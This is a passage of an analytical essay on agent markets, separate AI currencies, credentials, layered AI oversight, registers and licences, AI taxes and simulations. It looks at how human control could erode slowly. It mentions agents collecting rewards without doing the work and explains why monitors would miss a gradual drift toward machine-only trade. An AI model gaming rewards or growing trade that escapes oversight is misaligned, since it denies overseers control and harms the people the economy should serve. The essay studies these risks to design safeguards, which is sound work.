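For demand closure, it matters more who receives new credits. If only people receive them, all spending in the market starts with a person. But suppose 1,000 people get 100 credits each a month, and automated firms keep what they earn. After five years there are 6 million credits, and the credits issued each month are less than 2 percent of the total. The firms could outbid people with their savings. Credits that expired after a month would prevent this, but they would also make it hard for a firm to save for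 anything useful.

### Public goals, credentials and overseers

Tomašev and colleagues propose directing some agent markets at public goals, an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on "mission" economies. An agent might earn credits for solving a problem in clean energy, then pass some on to the agents whose data it used. Tomašev and colleagues also report the main criticisms of such policies, including that governments tend to pick winners and that progress on one goal can cause harm elsewhere. Agents might also find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

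Payments for meeting a badly chosen goal could finance a self-sustaining loop. If a government paid for every new gigawatt of solar power, automated firms could earn credits by building solar farms that supply only their own data centres. The government could avoid this by paying instead for clean electricity that reaches households.

Agents would prove their track records with verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates. A marketplace could certify that a seller's agent has completed 1,000 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before ordering. Regulators could revoke credentials or ban trade with unregistered agents. Anyone claiming an equal budget would need proof of personhood, which shows that the claimant is a real human who hasn't already claimed one. The Worldcoin project scans people's irises for this purpose.

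Agents trade too fast for people to check everything, so oversight would have three levels. AI overseers would watch every trade, automated adjudicators would freeze suspicious accounts and gather evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. If agents make 10 million trades a day, the overseers flag one in a thousand, and the adjudicators settle 99 percent of those, people have 100 cases a day to decide. This could work well against fraud, but it would work much less well against a gradual shift towards trade between machines, because each purchase would look ordinary.

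### Would separation help against a slow loss of control?

Tomašev and colleagues mostly worry about crashes, inequality and job losses. They mention disempowerment briefly, as something people might feel if they leave too many choices to AI assistants. They don't discuss whether an agent market could eventually run without people. A fully sealed market would be useless to people, but Alexander's steel and robot companies could still grow inside one.

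A separate currency might even help self-sustaining economies form. Suppose an automated firm earns 100 credits a month but can exchange only 20 for dollars. It has to save the other 80 or spend them on other agents' products, and that spending brings the market closer to demand closure. The firm's owner can't take out more than 20 a month either, so the exchange limit that contains a crash would also prevent her from testing her control by demanding a large dividend.

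Limiting how fast money can leave would be better than limiting the total that can leave. If each holder could exchange 1 percent of their remaining credits a day, very little would leave during a 15-minute panic, but an owner could still take out half her money in about ten weeks.

Whether a separate currency would hide trade from people depends on who can read the records. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-proof record of everything agents do, which would give investigators far more information than bank transfers do. But they also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove one fact, such as having enough money, without revealing anything else. They see an advantage in making it hard for outsiders to link an agent's transactions over time. This protects users' privacy, but an investigator needs those links to learn whether all of a firm's customers are other agents. Trade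 in credits might also be missing from GDP until statisticians worked out what a credit was worth.

Physical closure depends on what the agents can buy, regardless of the currency they use. A market limited to data, software and computing time can't make its own chips or electricity, so people could always cut it off. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping agent markets away from critical infrastructure, which would preserve people's ability to do this. The earlier paper is less cautious because it also describes robots that pay each other for work and software that runs energy grids and fleets of machines.

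The follow-up also recommends searching for circular transactions and for stable groups of agents that work closely together, to catch collusion and groups that together become as capable as an AGI. The same search could find firms that mainly supply each other. The follow-up also recommends preventing any group from controlling too much computing power.

### Registers and licences for agents

Hadfield and Koh ask which institutions agents would need in an ordinary market. People needed legal identities before they could trade widely with strangers. In ancient Athens, for example, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract.

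Agents might also have to register, either under the name of a person or company that answers for them or as legal persons with their own assets. Making a named owner answer for an agent is difficult because the law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee, and an instruction such as "go make $1 million" leaves an agent free to act in ways its owner might not expect. It is unclear how long a register should keep a record of a broken contract. Keeping records for longer discourages cheating, but it can also lead buyers to send all their business to a few agents with long, favourable histories.

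Registration would mainly affect owner control, by identifying someone to contact when something goes wrong, though that person might be unable to stop the agent. Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents working in fields such as finance, law or critical infrastructure. Licences could affect physical closure, since a regulator could refuse to let agents run power stations without human staff. But registers and licences wouldn't prevent demand closure, because two licensed firms could sell to each other indefinitely.

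Testing agents before licensing them might help with a more basic problem, which is that an automated economy could stop producing goods for people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines make more than enough copies to replace themselves, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from other machines. In every stable outcome of the model, machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero.

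Suppose ordinary machines exactly replace themselves each year, while each mutant leaves 1.1 copies. If mutants make up 1 percent of machines at the start, they make up half after about 48 years. This assumes that nobody recognises the mutants, so good tests would undermine the result. But regulators would have to keep testing, because any mutants they missed would go on multiplying.

### Taxing AI computation

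*Position* proposes a tax on the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company would pay 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the customer's country even if the data centre was abroad. Cloud companies would check the AI companies' token counts. If they couldn't verify a count, the AI company would pay a standard amount for that type of model, and auditors could inspect the model as a last resort.

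The tax would barely affect trade between automated firms, because it exempts sales to businesses. If an AI company sells $10 million of tokens to households and $100 million to automated firms, the tax raises $1 million, compared with $11 million without the exemption. It would also make AI more expensive for people than for firms, which slightly favours automated firms as customers. Firms that run their own models buy no tokens, a problem that a proposed register of advanced chips is meant to solve.

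They deliberately address only the stage when people are still the main consumers. At that stage, a government could use revenue from the tax to keep people buying, which might delay demand closure. The tax wouldn't affect physical closure or owner control.

A tax on computing operations could reach firms that run their own models, if authorities could find their chips. *Position* objects that a company that learns to produce the same answer with half the computing would pay half the tax, although it replaces just as much human work. That is a problem if the tax is meant to make up for lost wages, but less of one if the worry is that machines will outbid people for energy, since halving the computing should also save electricity.

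*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests tiny taxes on transactions between agents to discourage spam and excessive haggling. Unlike the token tax, these would fall on trade between machines, but a tax small enough for ordinary businesses to bear would hardly slow a loop as productive as the one between the steel and robot companies.

### Trials and rules so far

Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers routinely, and US regulators extended them to individual shares after the flash crash. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, would tax token use to fund public jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5 percent.

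Computation is hard to define in law. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would put a price on "computational processing" and measure it in units of 10 kilobytes, which Leahey (2026) finds odd. By that measure, a one-megabyte photograph counts as much as the plain text of a long novel.

Electricity is easier to measure. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. It is projected to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The tax would apply whether the computing served households or other machines, so it would raise a loop's costs as well. Two Brookings economists Leddy quotes doubt that any special tax on AI would achieve what its supporters hope, and would rather reform how capital in general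 is taxed. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out many more options, including robot taxes and public ownership.

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) ran an experiment in a simulated town with play money. They put 100 agents in charge of wages, prices and businesses in a copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. When tourist demand rose 12-fold, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages barely moved and the agents changed only 0.3 percent of menu prices. The researchers also gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and much later those agents still held 96.7 percent of the money.

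Firms that hoarded like this could not keep each other in business. But these agents were playing townspeople, and every result changed when Regmi and colleagues switched language models, so a firm instructed to grow might well spend everything it earned.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilots supervised by regulators, for example with agents that manage a university campus's electricity. If such a pilot used credits, its organisers could stop issuing them to students and staff for a few months and see whether the agents kept trading. If trading continued, the organisers would have found a small case of demand closure in a market they could still switch off.
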